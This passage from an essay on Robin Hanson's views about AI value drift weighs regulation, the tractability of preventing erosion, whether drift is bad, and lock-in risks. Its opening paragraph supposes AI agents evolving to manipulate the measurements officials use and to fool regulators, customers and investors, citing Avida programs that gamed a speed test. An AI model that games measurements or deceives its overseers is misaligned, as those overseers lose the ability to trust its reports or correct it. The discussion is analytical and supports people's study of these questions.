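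Officials could instead tie permits to measured results, much as futarchy would tie policy to measured goals. This would make personal persuasion less useful, but agents would then evolve to manipulate the measurements, as the programs in Avida did when Ofria tested them for speed. None of these designs completely removes selection for influence, but the harm it does depends on how agents gain favour. If officials can recognise honest service, an agent that wants more copies has to serve people well, which is the condition for helpful behaviour to survive in Lo and Zhao's model. Without a regulator, agents would still be selected for pleasing customers and investors, who are no harder to fool than officials.

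### Would deliberate effort achieve much?

Assadi raises a different doubt. He defines the tractability of value erosion as

P(value erosion) − P(value erosion given an effort to stop it)

Regulation may make little difference, for the same reason that value erosion is worrying. People who consider erosion likely tend to believe that competition shapes history more than decisions do, and on that view a decision to regulate won't achieve much.

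Someone unsure whether competition overrides politics can still have reason to act. Suppose you think there is a 50 per cent chance that it does. In that case, the risk of value erosion is 80 per cent whatever anyone does. If politics matters instead, an effort would cut the risk from 20 to 10 per cent. The effort would therefore lower your overall risk from 50 to 45 per cent, even though four fifths of the original risk comes from the case where it makes no difference.

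The effort would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of an equally bad permanent tyranny by more than those five points. That would more than double Caplan's estimate, which seems unlikely under a treaty for counting chips but quite possible under a world government with a monopoly on force. Historical evidence on the main doubt is mixed, since nobody could have stopped the spread of farming but governments did restrict CFCs.

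### Is value drift bad?

Whether regulation is worth attempting depends on how bad the drift would be. According to Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson asked the AI researcher Katja Grace why descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as people today choose for themselves. If the engineers of 1960 had decided what all later computers could be like, the result would probably have been poor. Every generation risks that its descendants will forget what it cared about, and Hanson thinks removing that risk is neither feasible nor fair. In *AI is Acceleration* (2026), he adds that ancestors have usually made great sacrifices for their descendants even while disapproving of them. Stopping change would require unprecedented powers over those descendants.

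The custom of accepting value drift does not show that the drift was harmless. As a reader of *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* points out, earlier people did not endorse the loss of their values. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who also debated Hanson, thinks most of them would endorse today's values, such as the abolition of slavery, if they had time to reflect. Hanson answers with changes they might never accept, such as abandoning their gods, neglecting family lineages and talking back to authority. Mowshowitz's test is still useful because it doesn't rely on either generation's first reaction. Asking only the descendants would prove little, since drift would have shaped their answer.

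Hanson also presses Grace on what should survive. A person may not mind losing a song if people still enjoy hip hop, losing hip hop if there is still music, or even losing music if something equally complex and expressive replaces it. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that you have a reason to preserve whatever you value. She would find no value in a world where nothing happens except that a number in a ledger grows. Her reply doesn't settle where to stop, but a preference can be unclear in borderline cases and still rule out that world.

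Bostrom's case against drift concerns that extreme. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Hanson reprints, Bostrom warns that competition might leave no place for music, friendship or even consciousness. Hanson also quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who says that if future agents are merely indifferent, rather than hostile, to something people value, the world will not conform to that value in the long run.

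The view that later generations may rightly hold different values is strongest when those generations think, feel and can give reasons for what they want. It does not justify a future without conscious beings, because nobody would be there to benefit from having chosen differently. Hanson doubts that evolution would produce anything like a universe of paperclips, and he expects AIs to inherit human concerns. He may be right that they will start with those concerns, but he also predicts that selection will eventually leave agents that value descendants above all, and he has no argument that such agents must have lives worth living.

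Change alone does not make drift bad either. Assadi notes that fitness and moral worth are different properties, although competition has produced much of what is good in the present world. The cause of a change therefore matters. People who abandon a practice because they have understood an objection to it have at least given the change some test on its merits. But if agents that honour a commitment disappear because it slowed them down, their disappearance is not evidence about whether the commitment was right. The distinction is hard to apply because, as Hanson argued to Mowshowitz, people mostly adjust their attitudes to a changing world and seldom change them in response to argument.

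### Locking in a mistake

Present values surely contain mistakes that nobody has yet recognised, so permanent lock-in would prevent moral progress as well as bad drift. If a society that kept slaves had used the methods Finnveden and colleagues describe to store its founders' minds and consult them for ever, it would have preserved slavery. Hanson fears a milder form of lock-in, in which humanity controls its descendants so tightly that it never leaves the solar system and slowly decays.

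Grace asks whether people could merely delay change until they had more control over future values. Hanson doubts a delay would matter in the long run, because people learn more by building things than by thinking about them in advance. A delay is still much less dangerous than lock-in, because people can end it if it proves mistaken. Drift may cause permanent losses unless somebody has kept a copy of what was lost.

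Some kinds of rule carry a greater risk of lock-in than others. Limits on how fast lineages may multiply would slow selection without prescribing anyone's values. Rules on what agents inherit are riskier. Bostrom's space colonists, for example, would inherit a desire to obey certain laws, so they could never repeal one that turned out to be wrong. A third reader of Overcoming Bias would fix only broad principles, such as individual liberty, democratic accountability and the rule of law, and let institutions compete within them. He concedes that the hard part is keeping the principles abstract enough. Legislators could also make each rule expire unless people renewed it, but every renewal would give agents and their owners another chance to rewrite it in their favour.
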